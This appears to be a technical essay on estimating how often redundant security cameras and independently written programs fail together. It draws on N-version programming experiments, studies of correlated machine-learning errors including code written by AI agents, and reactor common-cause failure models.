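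According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a bug in the company's checking software let the file through despite its faulty content. Staff trusted the check partly because four earlier files of the same type had worked. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind on the main program, but that choice did not cover these files, so a customer who had held back new versions could still receive the faulty file along with everyone else.

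A crash of this kind is at least easy to count. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reported that by 29 July the number of its Windows sensors online was back to about 99% of the level before the update. If an update stopped every camera at a guarded site, the operators would know at once and could send people to watch the perimeter.

An update that only makes the detector worse gives no such warning. There seems to be no public record of an update silently lowering detection across a site's cameras. The lack of records is only weak evidence that this doesn't happen, because a loss that nobody notices is unlikely to be reported.

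The closest documented case is Volvo's March 2020 recall of cars whose automatic emergency braking might not detect obstacles because of an incompatibility between software and hardware. According to Volvo Cars' *NHTSA Recall 20V-144*, the regular brakes and all other functions still worked, so ordinary driving gave the owner little sign of a problem. NHTSA (2020), the US road safety regulator, put the number of potentially affected cars in the United States at 121,605, and AP's *Volvo recalls vehicles to fix automatic braking malfunction* reported more than 736,000 worldwide. These documents do not show that an update to cars already on the road caused the fault, but the case does show that a safety detector can have the same hidden defect in a very large number of copies.

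Suppose a silent update widens the detector's total blind spot from 5% to 10% of intrusions on the invented path with four useful cameras, and changes nothing else. Each camera's detection probability falls only from 0.90 to about 0.85, but the chance that all four miss doubles from 0.05 to 0.10. A tester who walks past one camera on ten randomly chosen days might not notice the change, because the camera would have missed once on average before the update and still has a 55% chance of missing at most once after it.

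Running the old and new versions on the same recordings would be a more direct check. Breast screening needs similar checks because vendors regularly update their commercial models. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares versions of one such product.

### Several cameras on one detector

Nobody appears to have published how often fixed security cameras running one detector miss the same object. The nearest measurement is in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026), which used a simulated car with five cameras in a row at the front. Nagao and Machida recorded 2,000 images from each camera and ran the same small detector, YOLOv8n, on all of them. They also ran five different detectors on the images from the centre camera alone. For each setup, they measured the share of errors common to all five cameras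 or all five models, averaged over the images.

| Number of cameras or models | Errors common to all: one model, several cameras | Errors common to all: several models, one camera |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| 2 | 0.155 | 0.096 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.068 |
| 4 | 0.114 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.097 | 0.044 |

Adding cameras that ran the same model helped, but five of them only halved the common errors. Running a second model on the same picture reduced them by as much, without extra cameras. If five detectors each had an error rate of 0.194 and their errors were independent, all five would be wrong at once about 0.0003 of the time.

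These figures have two limitations. The outermost cameras were only 1.2 metres apart and faced the same way, so their pictures were more alike than those from cameras spread along a fence. On the other hand, the measure counts false detections as well as misses. If one camera reports an object that isn't there and the next does not, the error no longer counts as common. An extra false detection also increases the total used to calculate the common share. That share can therefore fall without any camera finding an additional person, and the true gain in detection may be smaller than it appears from the table.

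Detectors with different names can still make the same errors. When Nagao and Machida combined three generations of the YOLO family on one picture, the common share was 0.131, almost the same as for three cameras running a single YOLO model. Combining three detectors with less similar designs, RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD, lowered it to 0.054. But choosing a different design doesn't always help, since SSD with YOLOv5n had the highest common share of the 21 pairs they tried, at 0.158.

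### Error correlations between separately trained models

Gottschalk and colleagues also varied what their paired networks shared, one element at a time. Changing the architecture or the method of setting the starting weights barely changed the correlation between errors. Giving each network its own training pictures lowered the correlation from 0.71 to 0.58 on handwritten letters, and from about 0.74 to 0.65 on small photographs of animals and machines.

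The separately trained networks were also less accurate, however. Average accuracy dropped from 91% to 90% on the letters and from 72% to 66% on the photographs. If two networks each have error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both wrong) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

By this formula, the two networks were both wrong on the same letter about 6.5% of the time, whether or not they shared training data. On the photographs, joint errors rose from about 22% with shared data to 26% with separate data. A buyer who looked only at the correlation would have chosen the worse pair. It is unclear why accuracy fell, since according to the paper every network received half of the data to make the comparison fair.

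Insurers have reason to study this, because customers whose models fail together may all make claims at once. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025), a study from the reinsurer Munich Re, examined three scenarios.

**Same data, different algorithms.** The team trained several kinds of model to predict Californian house prices, with 16,512 training and 4,128 test examples. All the error correlations were positive. The errors of random forests, XGBoost and generalized additive models were strongly correlated with one another, which the paper defines as a correlation above 0.7. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, with 2,000 training and 500 test images, the errors of two convolutional networks were closely correlated with each other but only weakly with those of the other methods. Error correlations were more widespread among large language models fine-tuned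 to classify financial news than among the image models. The paper attributes this to the language models' shared transformer architecture.

**Same data and algorithm, different inputs.** Eight XGBoost models of the house prices each left out a different input variable. The errors of all eight were moderately to strongly correlated. The correlations were strongest among models that left out an unimportant variable, such as the number of households, and kept the most useful ones, such as location and income.

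The team adapted the same pretrained image models to four datasets (photographs, satellite images, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing) by adding a small trainable layer for each. Models that did well on one dataset tended to do well on the others. VGG16 and VGG19, for example, had lower error rates than ResNet50 and ResNet101 on all four. Language models showed a similar pattern on related tasks, but a weaker one on sorting news by topic.

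Only the first two scenarios measure whether models fail on the same input. The third compares average error rates, so it shows that a poor base can weaken several products at once, but not that those products would miss the same intruder. The team also deliberately did not optimize the models' accuracy. For classification, it used a measure called φ_K, which is not on the same scale as the correlations from Gottschalk's experiments, so an analyst cannot put those values into the formula above. The study supports the general concern about shared data and similar algorithms, but gives no number for a camera system.

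### A shared flaw or a hard picture?

Two models may fail together because they have something in common, or because the input would defeat almost any model. Studies of object detectors show that these causes can be hard to tell apart. In *Detect2Rank* (2014), all the detectors tended to miss small objects, and combining three of them did not improve the results for the worst size group. *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors* (2020) found that three newer models also missed far more small objects than medium or large ones. Distant people cover few pixels, which makes them hard for any model to detect. But detectors compared on one benchmark have often trained on the same pictures, so shared training data could be part of the reason.

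Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that the answer depends on choices the analyst makes. Researchers use "monoculture" for models that agree more than they would if they were independent, so they need a baseline for how much agreement to expect. The simplest baseline uses only accuracy. Two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ should both be right or both be wrong with probability

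p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong 82% of the time. But when some images are harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's argument, the models agree more often than this even if they share nothing.

The study allowed for difficulty using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then checks whether models still agree more than those estimates predict. The study covered 72 language models that had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and a second collection of 451 models. Allowing for difficulty greatly reduced the excess agreement, which for some pairs changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

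That result doesn't show that hard questions explain the agreement, because the method estimates difficulty from the models' own mistakes. When the analysis included only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement among them almost vanished, because any question that the whole family got wrong looked hard. Adding models from other companies brought back some of the agreement within the OpenAI family. The same pattern appeared with 40 random forests that predicted people's incomes.

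Jo and colleagues also proved that for any pattern of joint errors there is some description of difficulty under which the models err independently. Error records alone therefore cannot rule out difficulty as the explanation for joint errors, and someone has to decide what counts as a legitimate difficulty. Fog probably should count, but being unlike anything in the training set probably should not, because another developer could have collected different pictures.

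An analyst can calculate the probability of interruption for an existing site without knowing whether the cameras miss intruders together because of fog or because of a gap in the training data. The calculation uses the share of intrusions that all the cameras miss, whatever the cause, and the difficulty function covers both causes in the same way.

A buyer considering a second model needs to know what causes the blind spot. Suppose the buyer at the invented site, which has a total blind spot in 5% of intrusions, plans to put a second model with the same overall miss rate on two of the four cameras. If the blind spot comes from fog that defeats both models, all four cameras will still miss about 5% of intrusions. If it comes from the first model's training data, and the second model has an equally large blind spot under different conditions, all four will miss only about 0.03%. The records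 from the four existing cameras would look the same in both cases.

The buyer can learn more by running the second model on recordings of test intrusions that the first one missed. The choice of models matters, because a buyer who tested only detectors from the YOLO family might conclude that the recordings were too hard for any software, when a detector such as FCOS would have found some of the people.

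### Why a site might still share one model

Pooling training data lets every camera benefit from rare examples that only some of them contributed. Suppose each of four cameras contributes 1,000 training examples, and on average one example in 1,000 shows some unusual condition. If each camera has its own model, trained only on that camera's examples, each model has a 37% chance of never having seen the condition. The chance that all four lack it is 0.37⁴, or 1.8%. One shared model trained on all 4,000 examples has the same 1.8% chance of lacking it. In the other 98% of cases, all four cameras run a model that has seen the condition, whereas with separate models an average of between two and three would.

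This optimistically assumes that one example is enough to learn from. It also leaves out weaknesses from an unlucky training run, which four separate models would be less likely to share. But it shows that splitting up a site's data can lower detection at individual cameras without making a complete gap less likely. The joint errors on photographs in Gottschalk's experiment are consistent with this.

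A shared model also makes testing more efficient, because a fault in the weights affects every camera and staff can combine results from all of them. After the silent update described above, ten walks past one camera had a 55% chance of showing no more misses than a healthy camera would average. For forty walks spread over four cameras, the chance falls to 28%, if conditions vary independently from walk to walk.

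Once staff find a fault in a shared model, they can correct it everywhere with one change, whereas four separate models might need four investigations and four rounds of retraining. Staff can also send a repair through the same channel as a bad update, provided the machines still work well enough to receive it. When CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file, computers that came online afterwards were safe, but many that had already crashed needed manual repair.

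## Whether separately written programs fail independently

A site that does not want to rely on one model can buy a second detector from another developer, hoping it will catch the people the first one misses. Since the 1970s, software engineers have tested a similar idea by having separate teams write the same program and checking whether the versions fail on the same inputs.

### From triplicated hardware to voting programs

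Eckhardt and Lee analysed N-version programming, in which separately written versions of a program vote on each output. Engineers took the idea from hardware, where two copies of a computer can outvote a third that breaks. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, accept that it is reasonable to assume physical breakdowns are independent if the copies have separate cabinets, power supplies and shielding. But programs don't wear out, and a programming error is there from the first day and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it.

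Suppose each of three versions fails on an input with probability p. A majority vote fails if at least two versions fail on the same input. If they fail independently, the probability of that is

3p² − 2p³

Butler and Finelli set p at one in a million and assumed that the program runs once a second. If the programs fail independently, the chance of a failed vote within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli calculated that the chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100.

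### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

In 1986, Knight and Leveson directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. By then, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used two for signals around Gothenburg.

Students in advanced computing classes wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The task came from an aerospace company. Each program receives simulated radar echoes, checks them against fifteen conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. An earlier experiment with the same problem had run into ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it before giving it to the students.

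The students were told not to discuss the work. For debugging, they received fifteen sets of inputs with the correct outputs. Each finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. The cases were different for each program, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no results, and any wrong result counted as a failure. Each input represented an unusual radar event. If one such event happens every ten minutes, a million inputs cover about twenty years of use.

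The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. The mean failure rate was about 0.0007. Even so, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs.

Some joint failures would happen by chance even if the programs failed independently. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, the probabilities that none fails, that exactly one fails and that more than one fails are

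P₀ = Π(1 − pᵢ)

P₁ = Σ pᵢ × P₀ / (1 − pᵢ)

P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁

With the 27 observed failure rates, P_more is about 0.000127, or 127 joint failures in a million inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives the same figure. The observed number of joint failures was almost ten times as high.

To check that luck could not explain the gap, Knight and Leveson calculated

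z = (K − n × P_more) / √(n × P_more × (1 − P_more))

where n is the number of inputs and K is the number on which two or more programs failed. The top line is the excess, about 1,128 inputs. The bottom line is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation, which is about 11. Their result was a z of 100.51, so the excess was about a hundred times the typical chance variation. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

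The excess of joint failures was largest for bigger groups of programs. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, where fewer than one would be expected if programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

Every fault that Knight and Leveson found in more than one program involved programs from both universities, so the students probably didn't make the same mistakes just because they had the same teachers. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them too. If those two programs had failed independently, they would probably have shared no failures.

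### Shared mistakes and shared failures

The paper explains two of the shared faults. In the first, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This would make no difference with exact arithmetic, but the programs had limited precision, and near 0 and 180 degrees the cosine barely changes when the angle does. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it caused two or more of them to fail on the same input only eight times.

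The other fault concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by taking one point as the corner of an angle and testing whether the angle is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed in all 37 cases where the second did. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been about 0.009.

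Knight and Leveson blamed neither fault on the specification. The programmers had misunderstood numerical analysis in one case and geometry in the other.

Programs can also fail together without sharing a mistake. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced failures to the code and found apparently different errors that still caused failures on the same inputs. Some inputs are special cases that create difficulty in several parts of the solution, so one programmer can go wrong in one part and another in a different part. This is what Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function would predict. A buyer therefore cannot establish that two detectors fail independently by showing that they have different weaknesses. One detector might miss a figure at the edge of a floodlit area because of the contrast, and another might miss it because of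 the shadow.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the originators of N-version programming, rejected the experiment, as did his former students Kelly, Lyu and Joseph. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis wrote dismissively of the "classroom programmers" in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Knight and Leveson pointed out that his UCLA experiments had also used students. He had paid them for a summer's work, but Knight and Leveson saw no reason why payment should make shared errors less likely. One of their own participants had more than ten years of professional experience, and his program still failed together with one written by a student who had none.

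Critics said that proper N-version programming follows rules for specification, isolation and communication, and that Knight and Leveson's experiment had measured only a casual imitation of it. Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the published definition and kept their programmers as isolated as UCLA had. They also cited their failure rate of 0.0007, compared with 0.27 in an earlier experiment by Kelly, though they conceded that Kelly's test inputs may have been unusually hard.

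Joseph objected that the programs had been tested too little, calling 200 acceptance cases completely unacceptable for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that these cases only checked whether a program was fit for the experiment, after its programmer had already tested it. They added that an experiment by Shimeall and Leveson had found extensive testing unlikely to catch the faults that cause joint failures.

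Critics said the problem in Knight and Leveson's experiment was too small. Its specification had six pages, while the one in a later UCLA experiment had 64. Knight and Leveson said theirs was short because it let the programmers choose their algorithms, which gave the programs more room to differ. The UCLA specification prescribed algorithms in detail.

The UCLA critics got different results, finding only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed from six programs before acceptance. Counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can also make them fail together. Knight and Leveson could find no sign that the UCLA team had tested for independence.

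The critics had no good answer to this last point, because their data did not include the statistic they needed to refute the result. Their complaint about method has more support. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, compared nine experiments and found that stricter procedures had reduced the number of shared faults. In a later flight-control experiment that used such procedures, the average group of three voting programs failed about 13 times less often than a single program. Bishop still concluded that nobody can assume separately written programs fail independently.

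Bishop also raised an issue that neither side of the dispute had addressed. The launch problem contains many "or" conditions, which are true if any one of several things is true. If a program gets one of those things wrong, the result is still right whenever another is true. The error shows only on inputs where all the others are false, and those inputs are the same for every program.

If such inputs make up a share s of the total, and two programs have unrelated internal errors at rates a and b, the first program fails with probability s × a, the second with probability s × b, and both together with probability s × a × b. The product rule gives s² × a × b, which is too low by a factor of 1/s. If s is 1%, joint failures are a hundred times more common than the rule predicts, even though the programmers' mistakes are unrelated. Bishop thought the launch problem might be something of a worst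 case for this effect. The tenfold excess is good evidence against independence, but it may be a poor guide to how large the excess is in other software.

### Two more experiments on one NASA problem

*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports a larger experiment, sponsored by NASA, on 20 versions of an aerospace program. Sixty programmers from four universities developed and certified the versions. The program estimates a vehicle's acceleration from eight sensors and has to keep working when some of them fail. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, the results also contradicted the assumption that versions fail independently. Knight was one of the researchers, so the experiment was not a wholly separate check, but Kelly, one of his critics, was also on the team.

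Bishop reports that the average group of three programs failed only four times less often than a single program. Between 60% and 80% of the groups, depending on the operating mode, masked every failure, but some of the others gained almost nothing from voting because two of their three programs had similar faults. Two quite different faults also caused many joint failures, because both were in the code that identifies broken sensors and tended to cause failures when a sensor's status changed.

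The best opposing evidence comes from the same problem. In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005), Cai, Lyu and Vouk reported on 34 programs that student teams in Hong Kong had written from a corrected specification. Only four of the programs failed on any of 100,000 random inputs. Two programs failed together on 57 inputs, and no input caused three or more to fail.

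If those four programs failed independently, their failure rates would produce about 62 joint failures, so there was no overall excess. But one pair failed together on 25 inputs instead of the expected 8 or so, and another pair never failed together, though 17 joint failures were expected. This is weak support for independence because so few programs failed, but it shows that a clear specification and careful work can leave few faults for programs to share.

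Cai and colleagues also estimated that three voting programs would be about 15,000 times more reliable than one. They counted each pair of jointly failing programs once, but each pair belongs to 32 groups of three. Counting it in all 32 reduces the gain to about 460 times.

### Programs written by AI agents

N-version programming stayed rare because three programs cost about three times as much as one. AI coding agents, which write, run and correct programs on their own, have removed most of that cost. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with agents in place of students.

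Five agent systems, running 23 models between them, attempted the original specification in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-case acceptance test. On a million random inputs, 27 of those 48 programs never failed, and one failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115.36 expected if failures were independent (z = 29.20). Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, there were 419 joint failures, compared with 2.70 expected.

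Among the 21 programs that failed at least once, 121 of the 210 possible pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of these pairs came from different agents or used different languages. The most common fault was again geometric. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that covers them. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far too big when the triangle is long and flat.

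Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a smaller group of failures, where the text leaves open how to measure an angle. It fits the circle mistake less well, since an agent that knew the geometry would have understood the wording.

Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three, and the mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a majority vote. In 11,844 groups the vote never failed. The other groups failed about 416 times on average, and none failed more than 419 times. Voting therefore removed the shared failures completely or hardly at all, presumably depending on whether two of the three programs had the circle mistake. Much of the fall in the mean came from outvoting the one very bad program, without which single programs would have averaged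 about 173 failures.

A study from July 2026 covers many more tasks. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve language models write programs for 224 competition problems, in five languages and with three styles of instruction. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. For the rest, they measured how much of the possible benefit a vote delivers:

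effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability if failures were independent − average reliability of its members)

A vote counts as reliable on a problem if it passes every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for votes among three and 0.91 for votes among five. The effectiveness was 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five, so voting gave less than half the benefit expected if programs failed independently.

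| How the voting programs were chosen | Effectiveness, three programs | Effectiveness, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in one programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All from one style of instruction | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From at least two styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing the model had the largest effect, and changing the instructions had almost no effect. The results also depended on which models were paired. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures overlapped least, reached 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five, while some pairs of weak models gained little or nothing from voting. No combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98.

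Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most of these came from the same mistake. Programs may therefore be less diverse than they look in testing.

These figures don't cover the largest models available, which the study left out partly because of cost. The study's prediction for independent failures also treats all tests of one kind as equally hard, so some of the lost benefit reflects hard tests rather than anything the models have in common, though the benefit is lost either way, as with fog and cameras.

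### From programs to cameras

In all these experiments, different people, agents or runs of a model wrote the software separately. The results apply most directly to a site that buys a second detector and runs it on the same cameras' pictures, because both detectors then receive identical inputs, as the programs did. The second detector should catch some of what the first one misses, but less than the product rule implies.

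The size of the shortfall does not carry over to the cameras, because they fail far more often. The 27 student programs failed on average 0.07% of the time, whereas each camera on the invented path misses 10% of intrusions. Two cameras can't both miss an intrusion more often than either one misses it, so the true chance of a joint miss is at most 10%, ten times the product rule's figure of 1%. For two programs that each fail 0.07% of the time, the true chance of a joint failure could be up to about 1,400 times the product rule's figure.

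The student programs' failures were only weakly correlated. A random pair of the 27 programs failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, 36 times what independence predicts. But for two programs with the average failure rate, this corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.018. The same correlation between two cameras that each miss 10% would raise the chance of a joint miss from 1% to 1.16%. The image classifiers that Gottschalk and colleagues tested had correlations between 0.25 and 0.74, so those experiments are the better guide to how strongly cameras' misses are correlated.

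Most of the programming experiments also combined programs by majority vote, but a site usually responds to an alarm from any one camera. Knight and Leveson's counts of how many programs failed on each input allow a comparison of the two arrangements. The figures below are averages over all possible pairs and groups of three.

| Arrangement | Observed failures per million inputs | Failures predicted by independence | Observed divided by predicted |
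|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 702 | 1 |
| Three programs, majority vote | 37 | 1.1 | 34 |
| Two programs, system fails only if both do | 13 | 0.36 | 36 |
| Three programs, system fails only if all do | 1.1 | 0.00016 | about 7,000 |

When one correct program is enough, two programs are less likely to fail than three that decide by majority vote. Bishop makes a similar comparison for systems in which either of two programs can shut down a plant. If nine programs in ten are free of faults, there is a 1% chance that both programs in such a pair are faulty, and a 2.8% chance that at least two programs in a voting group of three are.

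The any-alarm rule also avoids a problem with voting. In Nogueira's study, adding weaker programs to the best one could make the result worse, because they could outvote it. If either detector can raise the alarm, adding a second can never reduce detection, though it can add nuisance alarms. But the table also shows that the product rule's error grows quickly with the number of programs that must all fail, and a path with four useful cameras is such a case.

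The rate of joint failures also depends on how the inputs are chosen. Knight and Leveson drew theirs at random from a profile meant to resemble real use. Nobody has a comparable profile of intrusions, and intruders can choose when to come. If they favour dark or foggy nights, both hard cases and joint misses will be more common among real intrusions than in a random sample of conditions.

Four cameras that share a detector all run the same program, and only their pictures differ, so they start out more alike than any of the programs described so far. Nogueira's programs from a single model were at least different programs, and votes among them still lost about three-quarters of the benefit.

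The nearest equivalent in software is data diversity, Ammann and Knight's term for rerunning a program with slightly changed inputs. Their paper on programs from the 1986 experiment appears in Knight's *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (1987). They mapped some of the inputs on which a program failed to see when a changed input would help. These inputs formed regions with no gaps, so a changed input succeeded only if it fell outside the region.

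The failure regions varied enormously in size. Ammann and Knight mapped one by moving a radar point in steps of 0.2 units, but needed steps of a millionth of a unit for another. Larger shifts of the radar points escaped failures more often than smaller ones. By analogy, a second camera on a shared detector helps only if its view differs enough to fall outside the region where the model fails. Placing it a few metres along the fence may or may not be enough.

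## How to include dependence in a detection estimate

If four cameras on the invented path each miss 10% of intrusions, the product rule gives a one in 10,000 chance that all four miss the same intrusion. That rule assumes the misses are independent. To get a better estimate, the analyst has to either make a different assumption about how the misses overlap or stage intrusions and measure how often all four cameras miss.

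### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

Single-camera figures are enough to set limits on the joint miss. If n cameras have miss probabilities q₁ to qₙ, then

max(0, q₁ + … + qₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all miss) ≤ min(q₁, …, qₙ)

The upper limit holds because the cameras cannot all miss an intrusion that the best one detects. On the invented path this limit is 0.1, which is the true value if all four cameras always miss the same intrusions. The lower limit is zero, which would be right if, say, each camera missed a different tenth of intrusions. The probability of interruption is therefore between 0.9 and 1, so the four cameras together are guaranteed to detect only the 90% of intruders that any one would detect alone. Likewise, the two 95% sensors in DoD's 2006 example are guaranteed to detect only 95%, short of the 99% the designer needed.

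*Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) reviews ways to calculate with partial information about dependence. Even a little information can help. An analyst who learns that cameras 1 and 2 miss together in 4% of intrusions knows that all four cameras miss together in at most 4%.

On some paths the limits are already narrow. In Bennett and Sasser's three-sensor example, where EASI gave 0.352, the probability of interruption stays between about 0.35 and 0.36 whatever the dependence, because the first sensor accounts for most of it. Dependence matters most on paths where several good sensors can detect an intruder early enough for a response, because the product rule adds the most to the estimated protection there.

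### The beta-factor model

Reactor engineers have a standard way to allow for redundant equipment failing together. The beta-factor model splits each component's failure probability q into an independent part, (1 − β)q, and a part with a common cause, βq. It assumes that the common cause disables every component in the group. For n cameras, this gives

P(all miss) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

With q = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the probability that all four cameras miss is 0.01 + 0.09⁴, or about 0.010. That is about 100 times the product rule's figure, although 90% of each camera's misses are still independent. Even a β of 0.001 would double the product rule's figure. The 5% blind spot described earlier corresponds to a β of 0.5, because it causes half of each camera's misses.

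Reactor analysts can estimate β from records of past failures. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory search the industry's failure reports for common-cause events on behalf of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, and enter them in a database that analysts use to estimate the parameters of such models. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) gives typical values of 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher values when components share their environment, design or maintenance. On the invented path, the 1% to 10% range gives a joint miss probability between 0.0011 and 0.010.

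Software has no comparable record, so Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, estimated β from engineers' judgments. They studied a reactor shutdown system with eight processors running identical software. An engineer grades eight features of the system, including software diversity, input similarity and testing quality. Each grade is worth a number of points, and β is the total divided by 100,000. The software β was 0.43 for all eight processors and 0.57 for pairs that also received the same sensor signals. The corresponding hardware values were 0.045 and 0.12.

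With the two software values, the joint miss probability on the invented path would be 0.043 and 0.057. Each camera takes its own pictures, so the cameras might deserve a better grade for inputs. But even with the best input grade and the other seven grades unchanged, β would still be 0.33.

These numbers are no more reliable than the scoring scheme behind them. Shorthill and colleagues raised the upper limit of β from 0.3 in the hardware version to 0.999, and gave the most weight to diversity and inputs. They noted that the results matched their assumption that identical software fails mostly together, but this match gives the scheme little independent support. An older scheme calculates β by multiplying 19 scores between 0 and 1, where a low score means a strong defence. If eighteen defences score 0.99 and one scores 0.1, β is only 0.083, so one strong defence can produce a low β even when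 all the others are very weak.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the model to three AI agents that vote on an answer. It varies the shared fraction, β, between 0 and 1 instead of estimating it. An analyst can do the same for cameras, but this won't narrow the answer much. Once β is above a few per cent, the joint miss rate is almost exactly β times the miss rate of one camera, so a tenfold uncertainty in β leads to a nearly tenfold uncertainty in the joint miss rate.

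The model also makes the strong assumption that a common cause disables either every component or none. Lagos and Ávila compared it with models in which a shared shock can disable only some of the components. They gave all the models the same β for any two components and applied them to a system of thirty. With β at 20%, the average number of components lost in the first failure ranged from 1.24 to 6.0 across the models, so models that match on pairs can still differ widely on larger groups.

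An analyst can make the estimate more detailed by assigning each camera to more than one group, as Shorthill and colleagues did with their processors. Suppose all four cameras share a detector with a β of 0.1. Cameras 1 and 2 also share a lighting circuit, cameras 3 and 4 share another, and each circuit has a β of 0.2. The joint miss probability is then 0.01 + (0.02 + 0.07²)², or 0.0106. The lighting circuits add little to it because both would have to cause misses during the same intrusion.

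### Graded dependence between successive misses

Human reliability analysis, which estimates how often operators make mistakes, has formulas for a person who fails at one task and then attempts another. They come from a 1983 handbook by Swain and Guttmann. As Yang and Park (2026) show in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, all five of the handbook's formulas fit one expression. Written for cameras, it is

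P(miss | previous camera missed) = d + (1 − d)q

The degree of dependence, d, is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete. At high dependence, a camera that normally misses 10% of intrusions misses 55% of the intrusions that the previous camera missed. The probability that all four cameras miss an intrusion is then 0.1 × 0.55³, or about 0.017.

The analyst has to pick a level, and the levels have no documented basis. The handbook recommended revising them once data became available, but according to Yang and Park, analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park tested the levels by estimating d from the errors of student operators on a reactor simulator. For eight pairs of tasks, d ranged from 20% to 100%, always above the "moderate" level. But each estimate came from 12 to 16 trials with only one or two joint failures, and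 a pair with no joint failures would have given an estimate of zero, so the eight pairs can't show what is typical.

Path analysts have already used these formulas, beginning with Durán's 2010 dissertation at the University of Texas, *Probabilistic basis and assessment methodology for effectiveness of protecting nuclear materials*. It dealt with theft by insiders, and the "sensors" were people who check whether nuclear material is in its recorded location. Durán and Wyss (2011), in *Human Reliability-Based MC&A Methods for Evaluating the Effectiveness of Protecting Nuclear Material*, calculated the probability that daily checks over thirty days would catch a theft in time. If the first check had a 50% chance of success, this probability was 0.967 with zero dependence between days and 0.699 with high dependence.

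In *Extended Probabilistic Path Analysis to Evaluate Operational Strategies to Mitigate Insider Adversaries*, Durán and Wyss combined four kinds of recurring check with a site's physical protection. In one example, the chance of losing the material was 0.009. It rose to 0.145 if the thief performed two of the checks, and returned to 0.009 if someone else took over one of them.

Durán and Wyss also put the result of the previous step into the formula, whereas the handbook uses the basic miss probability, q, every time. At high dependence, their method raises the chance of another miss from 0.10 to 0.55, then 0.775, then 0.888.

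| Level of dependence | Chance that the second camera misses if the first did | All four miss, handbook | All four miss, Durán and Wyss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Low | 0.145 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | 0.229 | 0.0012 | 0.0034 |
| High | 0.55 | 0.017 | 0.038 |
| Complete | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

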